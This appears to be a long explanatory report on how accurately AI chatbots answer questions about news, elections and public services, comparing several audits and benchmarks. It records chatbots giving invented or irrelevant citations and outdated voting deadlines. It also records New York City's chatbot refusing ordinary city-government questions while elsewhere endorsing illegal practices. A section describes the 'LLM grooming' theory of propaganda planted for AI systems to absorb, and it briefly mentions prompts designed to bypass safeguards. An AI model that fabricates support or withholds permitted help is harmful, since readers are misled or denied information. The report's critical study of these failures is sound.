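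The search service may also supply an old copy of a page that has since changed. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) compared answers about 90 public web pages with fresh downloads of those pages. Anthropic's service gave outdated text for 20 of them. A control test, in which the text should always have matched, produced 3 mismatches. The results for three other services were inconclusive, partly because their answers did not show when they had fetched a page. A reader who opens the link to a page that has changed may find that it contradicts the answer, even though the model accurately copied the older text.

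The broadcasters' examples date from mid-2025, but the problem persists. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers ten weeks of daily tests, reports that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Its analysis covers only 22 questions, many of which the chatbots answered reliably.

### Links that do not support the answer

Sourcing was the most common serious problem in the broadcasters' study, and Gemini accounted for much of it. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Excluding Gemini lowers the average rate of sourcing issues from 31% to about 18%, and the share of answers with any significant issue from 45% to about 34%. The four chatbots differed little in accuracy, with major problems in 18–22% of each one's answers.

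The instructions may have made Gemini look worse. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. It told Canada's CBC that "CBC News reports highlight" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC. The EBU and BBC suspect that the request prompted this, so readers who don't ask for a particular outlet might see less of it. Also, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page.

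Other sourcing errors affected several chatbots:

- A link can lead to a real page that does not contain the claim. ChatGPT gave Swiss journalists a detailed answer about China's exports, and neither of its sources contained many of the figures.
- A link can be an invention. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible addresses for pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites.
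- A link can have nothing to do with the question. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico and used three. The rest included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.
- A source's silence can turn into a statement. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he had not.

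Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called irrelevant links "ceremonial citations". A long list of them can make an answer look well researched, and a reader would have to open each one to find out otherwise.

The graders were journalists assessing how chatbots had treated their own employers' work, and some of those employers have disputes with AI companies. CBC/Radio-Canada, for instance, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Deciding which problems are "significant" also takes judgement, and a journalist may well be stricter than an ordinary reader. But the invented links and the mistake about the dead Pope are factual errors regardless of who grades them.

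The chatbots were improving at the time. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in a similar BBC test in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. This comparison is rough because some chatbot versions differed between the two rounds. The EBU said in its press release on the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still used the October 2025 figures, which suggests that no later round had appeared.

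*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a more recent study of Google's search summaries, found fewer unsupported statements. The summaries cite credible sources, but nearly one claim in nine has no support in the cited pages. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, only a small fraction of those claims were fabrications, and the rest lacked a citation. An uncited claim may be true, but readers cannot quickly check it. Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

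A link to a government website is a good but limited sign that an answer is accurate. On average, 63–71% of the links a model gave for a question in the CIVI test led to an official site responsible for the matter. The GPT models had the highest shares, but one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, came seventh for accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most accurate answers despite being in the group with lower shares.

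### Planted content where reliable pages are scarce

A search about a well-covered event returns reports from many established outlets, but a search about an obscure claim may return only pages by the people who invented it. Researchers call this gap in reliable coverage a data void. A propagandist can exploit one by publishing a story that no serious outlet has a reason to mention and waiting for someone to ask about it.

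The best-known suspected source of false chatbot answers is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures. Some researchers believe the articles are meant mainly for AI systems, which would absorb them in training or find them when searching the web. This theory is known as "LLM grooming".

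NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reported in March 2025 that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation, repeating each several times, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the story. The researchers attribute these citations to missing coverage, not manipulation, because they came from narrow questions whose details matched Pravda articles and did not appear in mainstream news. They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

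Their evidence shows that people are unlikely to meet this material by accident, but it is weaker evidence that nobody is planting it deliberately. Someone planting stories for chatbots to find would naturally choose narrow subjects without other coverage, and this would produce the same pattern of citations. The test also took place on a single day in April 2025.

Chatbots cite other sources linked to the Russian state more often than they cite the Pravda network. For the ISD investigation *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% cited a source with links to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site connected to an intelligence agency. Only two links led to the Pravda network. The share of answers citing state-linked sources rose from 11% for neutral questions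 to 18% for questions with a pro-Russian slant and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a fixed view, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians.

These percentages count sources, not false statements. A chatbot may cite the Russian foreign ministry to report Russia's position. The origin of a source is also not always visible. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and listed it alongside verified sources. Blocking RT's own web address would not have excluded this copy.

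NewsGuard regularly audits whether chatbots repeat false claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the audits use neutral questions, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and malicious prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The Decoder reports that one question in the August 2025 audit was whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim that came from a Russian influence operation. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots in that audit repeated false claims in 35% of their answers overall, up from 18% in August 2024.

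The "doubling" leaves out a fall in refusals, from 31% of the time in August 2024 to none a year later, which NewsGuard attributes to the arrival of web search. Because the chatbots stopped declining to answer, they corrected the false claim more often as well as repeating it more often, and the share of corrections rose from 51% to 65%. The rate of false answers also varies from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20%, a month before the 35%, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a little over 28% for January 2026. The January audit used only ten false claims, so a few hard ones could change the average considerably.

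Chatbots did better in the most recent test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

| Test | Kinds of prompt | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Corrected the claim |
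|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | Neutral, leading, malicious | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| NewsGuard, July 2025 | Neutral, leading, malicious | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Neutral, leading, malicious | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Neutral, leading | About 25% failed or gave a muddled answer | Not separate | About 75% |

The improvement from 65% to about 75% is weak evidence of progress. NPR left out the malicious prompts, which should make the test easier, and it tested a different set of chatbots. NewsGuard had also found a 75% correction rate in July 2025, with the malicious prompts included. NPR's figure is probably more relevant to ordinary readers, though, since few people try to trick a chatbot into repeating propaganda.

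NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines did. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, called chatbots with web access a "good way for users to start to investigate" such claims. He recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

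Some answers contained a correction that a hurried reader would miss. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published it; the source was a fake video in its name. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

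AI summaries in search engines did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries corrected the false story most of the time, but when Bing showed a summary, it usually failed to correct the story. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which the summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

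## Errors about voting and elections

On Election Day in November 2026, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people who raised these subjects wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Several groups had audited chatbots on similar questions before the vote. Auditors put a fixed set of questions to chatbots and grade the replies, usually against reference answers they compile from official sources.

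Four of these audits had headline failure rates of 0%, 14%, 29% and 90%. They tested many of the same chatbots, so most of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions and grading.

### How often answers to voters fall short

In June 2026, ISD put 20 questions for each of ten states to six models, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. It published its audit in September. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ones a voter might well ask, such as whether someone else may return their ballot. The other five each contained a false or misleading claim. ISD used the models available for free, with web search turned on.

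For each ordinary question, the researchers compiled everything a voter would need to know in June: the basic fact, deadlines, exceptions and any upcoming changes. A language model flagged possible faults in each reply, and seven analysts then graded the replies.

| Grade | What it means | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Current, correct and enough to act on | 71% | 55% |
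| Incomplete or unclear | Right at its core, but missing something the voter may need | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | Old rules or dates given as current, or a false statement | 12% | 18% |

The Spanish figure for incomplete answers is 100% minus the other two figures. The English column adds up to less than 100% because of rounding. ISD puts the total for all faulty English answers at 29%.

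ISD says 12% of English answers could mislead people and affect their ability to vote. It describes the 16% that were incomplete as accurate but lacking some useful information. But its grading rules define an incomplete answer as one where "a voter following it could hit a failure", such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Under that rule, all 29% of answers that were misleading or incomplete could prevent someone from casting a valid vote.

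A voter without identification who never hears about provisional ballots may go home without voting, but someone who reads about only two of the three ways to register can still register. Some of the answers graded inaccurate were right about the question asked and wrong about a side issue. The share of answers that could stop someone voting is therefore uncertain, and may be higher or lower than 12%.

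*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a much larger audit, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, close to ISD's 12%. The auditors took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about 63 competitive races. They judged that only 5.9% of the answers could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If harmful answers made up the same share of ISD's outdated and inaccurate answers as of this audit's, they would be about 5% of all ISD's English answers, before counting any harmful omissions.

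### Rules that had recently changed

On four of ISD's questions, between seven and nine of the twelve answers (six models in two languages) were outdated or inaccurate. Three of the four involved a rule that had changed within the previous few years:

- In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that officials cannot reject a mail ballot solely because the voter wrote the wrong date on the envelope, or none. Every model gave the old rule in at least one language.
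- Minnesota used to require a registered Minnesota voter or a notary to witness an absentee ballot. Since 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or over can do it, but models often repeated the old requirement.
- Arizona temporarily shortened the time that voters have to fix a signature problem on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline.

The fourth question, from Ohio, was whether someone who missed the deadline for changing their address could still vote. The answer depends on the voter's circumstances, and models often oversimplified it or named the wrong polling place.

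The results by state suggest two causes of error. No model got more than 70% of its Arizona answers fully right, and the gap between best and worst was only 23 percentage points. ISD infers that current information about Arizona's rules was hard for any model to find. In North Carolina, the best model scored 87% and the worst 27%, so the information was available but some models didn't use it. Georgia had the fewest outdated or inaccurate answers, at 7%, and Ohio the most, at 28%.

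Some errors were unrelated to recent law. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. DeepSeek gave the election year as 2025 in 36 answers. Answers from several models suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, though doing so is a crime in some states.

Chatbots were also more likely to explain a rule when asked about it directly. Utah asks people who vote by mail to fill in a four-digit identification number, but still counts a ballot without one if the signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three other questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and 4 of those 9 explained that a ballot without it could still count. Voters who did not already know about the rule were therefore unlikely to learn of it by asking a general question.

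Answers without any links were much worse than the rest. Only about a third of them were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. ISD thinks the model had probably not searched the web in these cases.

### The gap between English and Spanish

Every model did worse in Spanish. The table gives the share of ordinary voter questions that each model answered accurately and completely. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops ISD reports.

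| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Each percentage is based on 150 answers, and ISD asked each question only once, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini in English could be due to chance. The drop in Spanish is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

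Omissions account for about 64% of the drop from English to Spanish. Spanish answers were more likely to get the basic point right but leave out the deadline, the exception or some of the accepted documents. They were about as long as the English answers, so length doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation caused other problems, such as blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. On the simplest question, whether one can vote by mail in a given state, 77% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones.

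Outdated and inaccurate answers also rose from 12% to 18%. ISD understates this rise of 6 percentage points by calling it "6 percent more likely". A Spanish speaker was about 50% more likely to get such an answer.

ISD expects the gap between English and Spanish to persist as models improve, because the models seem to have the information but leave it out. The scores only partly support this. GPT-5.5, which scored highest in English, lost only 7 points in Spanish, but Gemini scored nearly as high in English and lost more than 20.

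Gardner reports that, from September, the auditors asked four questions in Spanish about races in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. They got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the links to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, so a reader would usually have had to check the answer in English.

### False claims about fraud

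Chatbots handled false claims about elections much better than deadlines. ISD asked each model five loaded questions per state, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio "without getting caught", or whether a voting machine can flip a vote in Pennsylvania. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, and no model did so more than 4% of the time. ISD notes that other researchers have found the same, citing *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a brief from the Brennan Center for Justice. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, discussed it with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

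Chatbots did worse with the false premises in the BBC news test, but those concerned recent news stories. Journalists and officials have been writing about voting machines and noncitizen voters for years, so a model that searches for a well-known rumour like these will find the fact-checks. ISD makes the same point and warns that its results may not hold for new or very local rumours. ISD also asked each question only once, in a new conversation, and a user who keeps arguing might get a more agreeable answer.

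The remaining answers were mostly ambiguous. Muse Spark hedged on 22% of the English questions and Gemini on 18%, while no other model exceeded 4%. ISD treats hedging as a weaker response, but some of its questions can't be clearly refuted. One is how many North Carolina elections "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) could have influenced without anyone knowing. The state had a case of illegal harvesting in 2018, mentioned in another ISD question, and nobody can count undetected cases. An answer that admits this is arguably better than a flat denial.

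A language model graded all these answers. Analysts checked 5% of them by hand and estimated the model's grading accuracy at between 92% and 100%. A grading error of a few percentage points would not change the main result, but it could easily change a chatbot's count of affirmed claims from one to three.

### Sending voters to the official site

A chatbot can limit the damage from a wrong or incomplete answer by sending the voter to the office that runs the election. States United treats such referrals as the most important thing it measured. It collected 899 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in two rounds, in September and October 2025 and in January and February 2026. In the second round, 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers and 55.6% of Google's written summaries mentioned the state's election site. On many days, Google showed only a list of links instead of a written summary. These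 lists never mentioned the state's election site, although some of the links led to government pages.

ChatGPT mentioned the official state site 88.2% of the time when asked for the nearest polling place, compared with 33.6% for all other questions. The chatbot does not know the voter's address, so it has little choice but to point to the state's lookup tool. When it can answer a question itself, it usually does so without mentioning the official site.

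The rate of factual errors fell from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google in the first round to zero for both in the second. The rounds are not directly comparable, because the first covered three basic questions in six states and the second covered more kinds of question in three of those states. Many of Google's second-round replies were also just lists of links, which contained no claims that could be false.

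Answers without factual errors could still mislead voters by leaving out candidates. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT omitted declared candidates 88.9% of the time. Many of the omissions were in answers about Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting more. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts, but voters shouldn’t rely on it*, Thania Sanchez, the group's head of research, said that an answer may name the Republican and the Democrat and leave voters thinking that no one else is running. Answers about candidates almost never linked to the state's election site, where voters could have found the full list.

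States United also asked Google's AI why it had stopped writing summaries. The reply mentioned reducing hallucinations and making AI search "more monetizable", and the group treats this as evidence of Google's motives. It is poor evidence, because a language model can invent a plausible business reason as easily as a plausible date.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models in ISD's audit, but on ordinary voter questions, 95% of GPT-5.5's links led to government sites, compared with 38% of Gemini's. Official links therefore do not seem to explain which models answer well, though they still help a voter who wants to check a deadline. On the loaded questions, Grok and GPT-5.5 sent users to reliable sources more than 90% of the time, and Muse Spark did so about 40% of the time.

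### The dispute over developer interfaces

The audit for Innovating for the Public Good found large differences among the seven products it covered. Gardner reports that a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

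An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the result, telling NPR that the auditors had used a developer interface (API) for part of the work, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). An API lets a programmer's software send questions straight to a model, without the standing instructions, filters and notices that the company's consumer app adds. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the app and found them similar.

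ISD tested five of its six models through developer interfaces and lists the same difference among its limitations. For the sixth, Muse Spark, it typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offers no comparable interface. ISD warns against comparing Muse Spark directly with the others.

The argument goes back to at least 2024, when testers used developer interfaces and Meta objected that its Llama 2 was "a model for developers". The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) replied that public chatbots such as Poe and Perplexity Labs were running on Llama 2. That was a good reply for Llama 2, since voters could reach it through those services, but it is weaker for Claude, because most people who ask Claude about voting presumably use Anthropic's own app.

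States United describes a banner that Claude's app shows with election questions, pointing users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. A developer interface leaves out this safeguard. Because the banner sits outside the model's reply, an audit that records only the reply will also miss it. A voter who followed the banner might well find the right deadline, but the banner does not correct a wrong date in the reply, and some voters will read only the reply.

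Anthropic's objection therefore raises reasonable doubt about the figure of one in three but does not show that it is wrong. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ISD's English questions through a developer interface, so using such an interface does not by itself make a model inaccurate. The nonprofit's comparison addresses the objection directly, but it was an internal check. Publishing the pairs of answers, with the same questions asked through both routes on the same day, would do much to settle the matter.

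### Why the failure rates run from 0% to 90%

The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, whose experts judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection". An accurate answer fails if it has a partisan lean or, according to *Voters are using AI to fact check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, if it cites a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error, and this is the figure to compare with the other audits.

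| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | Interface and search | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISD, June 2026 | 15 ordinary and 5 loaded questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish | Six models | Developer interface for five, Meta's chatbot by hand; search on | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% of ordinary questions in English, 45% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 (Gardner) | Google autocomplete questions about 63 races | Seven products, including Google's search summaries | Partly a developer interface; answers cited web pages | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% on voting logistics; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
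| States United, early 2026 | Basic questions about voting and candidates in three states | ChatGPT and Google's search summaries | Public versions; answers cited web pages | Any statement that official sites contradict | 0%, with incomplete answers counted separately |
| Forum AI, May 2026 (Bloomberg Government) | News and politics, including elections | Four chatbots | Graders assessed the sources that answers cited | A factual error, bias or a poor choice of source | 90% of election answers; nearly 36% had a factual error |

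Counting only false or outdated statements, the four results become 12%, 13.9%, 0% and about 36%. Question difficulty explains much of the remaining difference. States United asked when the general election was, while ISD asked what happens when a signature does not match. ISD also chose states with recent legal changes and lawsuits, where models were most likely to be out of date, so its results overstate the error rate for the whole country.

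Longer answers also contain more statements that can be wrong. Suppose each statement has an independent 2% chance of being false. An answer with three statements then has about a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has about a 33% chance. A question about a candidate's record calls for a longer answer than one about a registration deadline. This may explain part of Forum AI's higher rate, even if its chatbots were no less reliable statement by statement.

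Error rates also depend on when chatbots are tested, because companies update their models and change how they handle election questions as a vote approaches. Chatbots have improved since early 2024. At that time, expert testers judged about half of the answers from five models inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One of the models, Llama 2, answered that Californians could vote by text message.

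None of the audits fully reproduces what a voter sees. ISD asked every question without an account or any earlier conversation, but a chatbot may tailor its answers to a regular user's past chats. Researchers at MIT are studying how much answers vary between users. They told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

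The four audits also cover only American elections, but voters elsewhere use chatbots too. Erikson (2026) notes in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that nearly 5% of British voters had used one to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so in October 2025.

### What happens after a wrong deadline

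Five of the six models gave the wrong deadline for fixing a ballot signature in Arizona. Suppose a voter in Phoenix mails her ballot in late October 2026, and the county tells her that she has to confirm her signature because the one on the envelope does not match the one on file. She asks a chatbot how long she has, and it replies that she has five business days after Election Day.

An Arizona voter counts from Election Day, Tuesday 3 November, and thinks her deadline is Tuesday 10 November, so she plans to call the county on Monday. But ISD explains that Arizona allows five calendar days for the 2026 elections, so the deadline is Sunday 8 November. Her call is a day late, and the county will not count her ballot.

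She could have saved her vote by calling the county at once, as many people would after hearing that their ballot was in trouble, or by opening a link in the chatbot's answer and seeing the right date. The county's notice might also have given the deadline. The false answer harms only someone who believes it, does not see the correct date elsewhere and waits until the last two days, so most people who read it would probably still have their votes counted.

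A chatbot that gives too early a registration deadline can keep eligible people from voting. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that in the 2024 test, four of five chatbots told voters in Nevada that registration closed weeks before Election Day, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019. Someone who believed this in the last week of the campaign would have had no reason to call anybody and would have stayed at home.

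State law can also limit the harm from a chatbot's mistake. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Michigan allows registration on Election Day, so a voter who trusted those dates could still have registered in person. The same error in Pennsylvania could have kept the voter from voting.

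None of these audits could identify a voter who failed to vote because of a chatbot, since researchers asked the questions and no real voter acted on the answers. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a study of how using AI affected people's knowledge of political issues, but people can understand the issues and still fail to cast a valid ballot.

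Pew's October survey implies that about eight million US adults were asking chatbots about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each received one answer and 5.9% of those answers could mislead, then roughly 470,000 people received a potentially misleading answer. The true number could be much lower, because ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, had a lower error rate on voting questions than the average for the seven products, or much higher, because many people ask more than one question. Nobody has measured how many people lost a vote because of such an answer.

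County election offices know whose ballots they rejected for a late signature or a missing document, so they could start by asking a sample of those voters where they had looked up the rules. People who stayed home because of a false deadline would be harder to find, since no office has a list of them.

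## Errors about public services, constitutions and court rulings

The British government puts its guidance on benefits, tax, passports and most other national services on one website, gov.uk. This gives auditors a single official source of reference answers, whereas American voting rules come from fifty states and thousands of local offices. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used gov.uk to build CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions with answers. The project came from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, and partners at NASA and several universities.

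The language model Qwen 2.5 wrote the questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of the site, wording the questions like requests for advice on forums such as Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers then put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and 500 to each of four ChatGPT models. Unlike the models in the CIVI test, these models had to answer from memory.

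### How CitizenQuery-UK scores an answer

Most answers about public services contain several statements, some right and some wrong. A helper model therefore splits both the chatbot's answer and the reference answer into single claims, then checks each of the chatbot's claims against the reference. Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

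score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer on renewing a passport contains five facts, and a chatbot replies with ten claims, five of which the reference supports. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, which is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average of 0.75.

The other five claims may be false, or true but absent from the reference. The score does not distinguish between these cases, so it is not an error rate. Recall also does not depend on which facts the supported claims cover. If all five supported claims restated the passport fee, the answer would still score 0.67 despite leaving out the other four facts. Majithia and colleagues write that their score penalizes redundancy, but their formula does not penalize repeating a supported fact.

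### Good typical answers and poor ones

The table gives results for six of the eleven models when they saw no sample answers first.

| Model | Abstained | Median score | Mean score | Extra claims, compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.4% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 5.4 |
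| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.81 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 5.7 |

The eleven models abstained on between 0 and 1.4% of questions. Even these figures may be too high, because the program that detects abstentions wrongly flags about 1 valid answer in 150. Only Kimi K2's rate is clearly above that error rate. Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so answering nearly all of them would be fine if the answers were reliably good.

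A median score does not reflect how bad the worst answers are. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.96 or more, but its mean was only 0.81. These figures and the published spread of the middle half of its scores imply that the worst quarter of its answers averaged 0.47 at most. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median but fewer very bad answers. Someone asking about a benefit sees only one answer and cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

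When the researchers first showed the models three sample answers, six models gave shorter replies, and all six except ChatGPT 5.2 scored lower. This indicates that the longer answers did not simply dilute good information.

The grading may be unreliable because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both split the answers into claims and checked them, and it was also one of the models tested. It had the third-highest mean score of the eleven, ahead of every ChatGPT model. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers, though they found that its judgements generally agreed with people's on a sample of 100 outputs.

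Some of the scores also look too high for such long answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku made nearly 17 more claims than the reference on average, but had a mean score of 0.87. If each supported claim matched a different fact, the reference would need about 57 facts for an answer that long to score 0.87, but the reference answers average about 500 characters, or 80 words. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but the gap is too large to be explained by the rough calculation alone. Either many claims repeated the same facts or the grader accepted claims that the reference did not contain.

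Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the ODI's policy conclusion that smaller models often do as well as large, expensive ones. Llama 3.1 8B's score is weak evidence for this because the model graded its own answers. Qwen3-32B, which is also fairly small and did no grading, had a mean score of 0.83, which gives the conclusion some independent support.

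The individual mistakes are easier to interpret than the scores. Llama 3.1 8B said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could send someone to court unnecessarily. GPT-OSS-20B said that Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people who bring up a child whose parents have died, depends on the death of the child. It also said that carers who receive other benefits for the child cannot claim it. The allowance is in fact paid on top of Child Benefit, so a grandparent who believed this answer would miss out on weekly payments.

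### New York City's own chatbot

Governments also offer chatbots themselves. The UK announced partnerships with Meta and Anthropic in January 2026 to develop AI assistants for public services. Mayor Eric Adams's administration in New York City had already launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. When announcing the launch, the city promised to put "security, transparency and responsibility" at the top of its priorities (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023).

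In March 2024, two news organizations, The Markup and THE CITY, found that New York City's chatbot was recommending illegal conduct. It told users that landlords did not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Quartz pointed out that the city's own website said such discrimination had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot also said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, said shops could refuse cash despite a 2020 law against this, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

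In this case the false answer was on the official site, which is where people who doubt a chatbot's answer about government are usually told to check. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had seen the danger. The Markup (2024) quotes him on an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, which led to a lawsuit against the airline. He said government could not lose "that kind of trust even one time".

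The city kept the chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). Adams promised to fix it, and the city rewrote the notice on the chatbot's page. According to THE CITY (2024), the old notice had warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new one called the chatbot a beta product and told people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice, even though it was a tool for business owners to check whether something was legal.

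The city improved some answers and seems to have restricted the questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it also added material from 311, the city's general information service. By that summer, refusals had also become a problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a question about business waste that the chatbot refused, with the reply that its knowledge covered only city government topics. It gave a detailed answer when asked again in the same words. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The city's own records for July and August listed 23 unanswered questions about government services, including who the mayor was.

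The auditors and the city disagreed about how often the chatbot failed, mostly because they divided the number of negative ratings by different totals. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in those two months and rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative. The city preferred to say that users rated about 2.25% of all responses negatively, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither figure measures accuracy, since annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating and a pleased user may have received a false answer.

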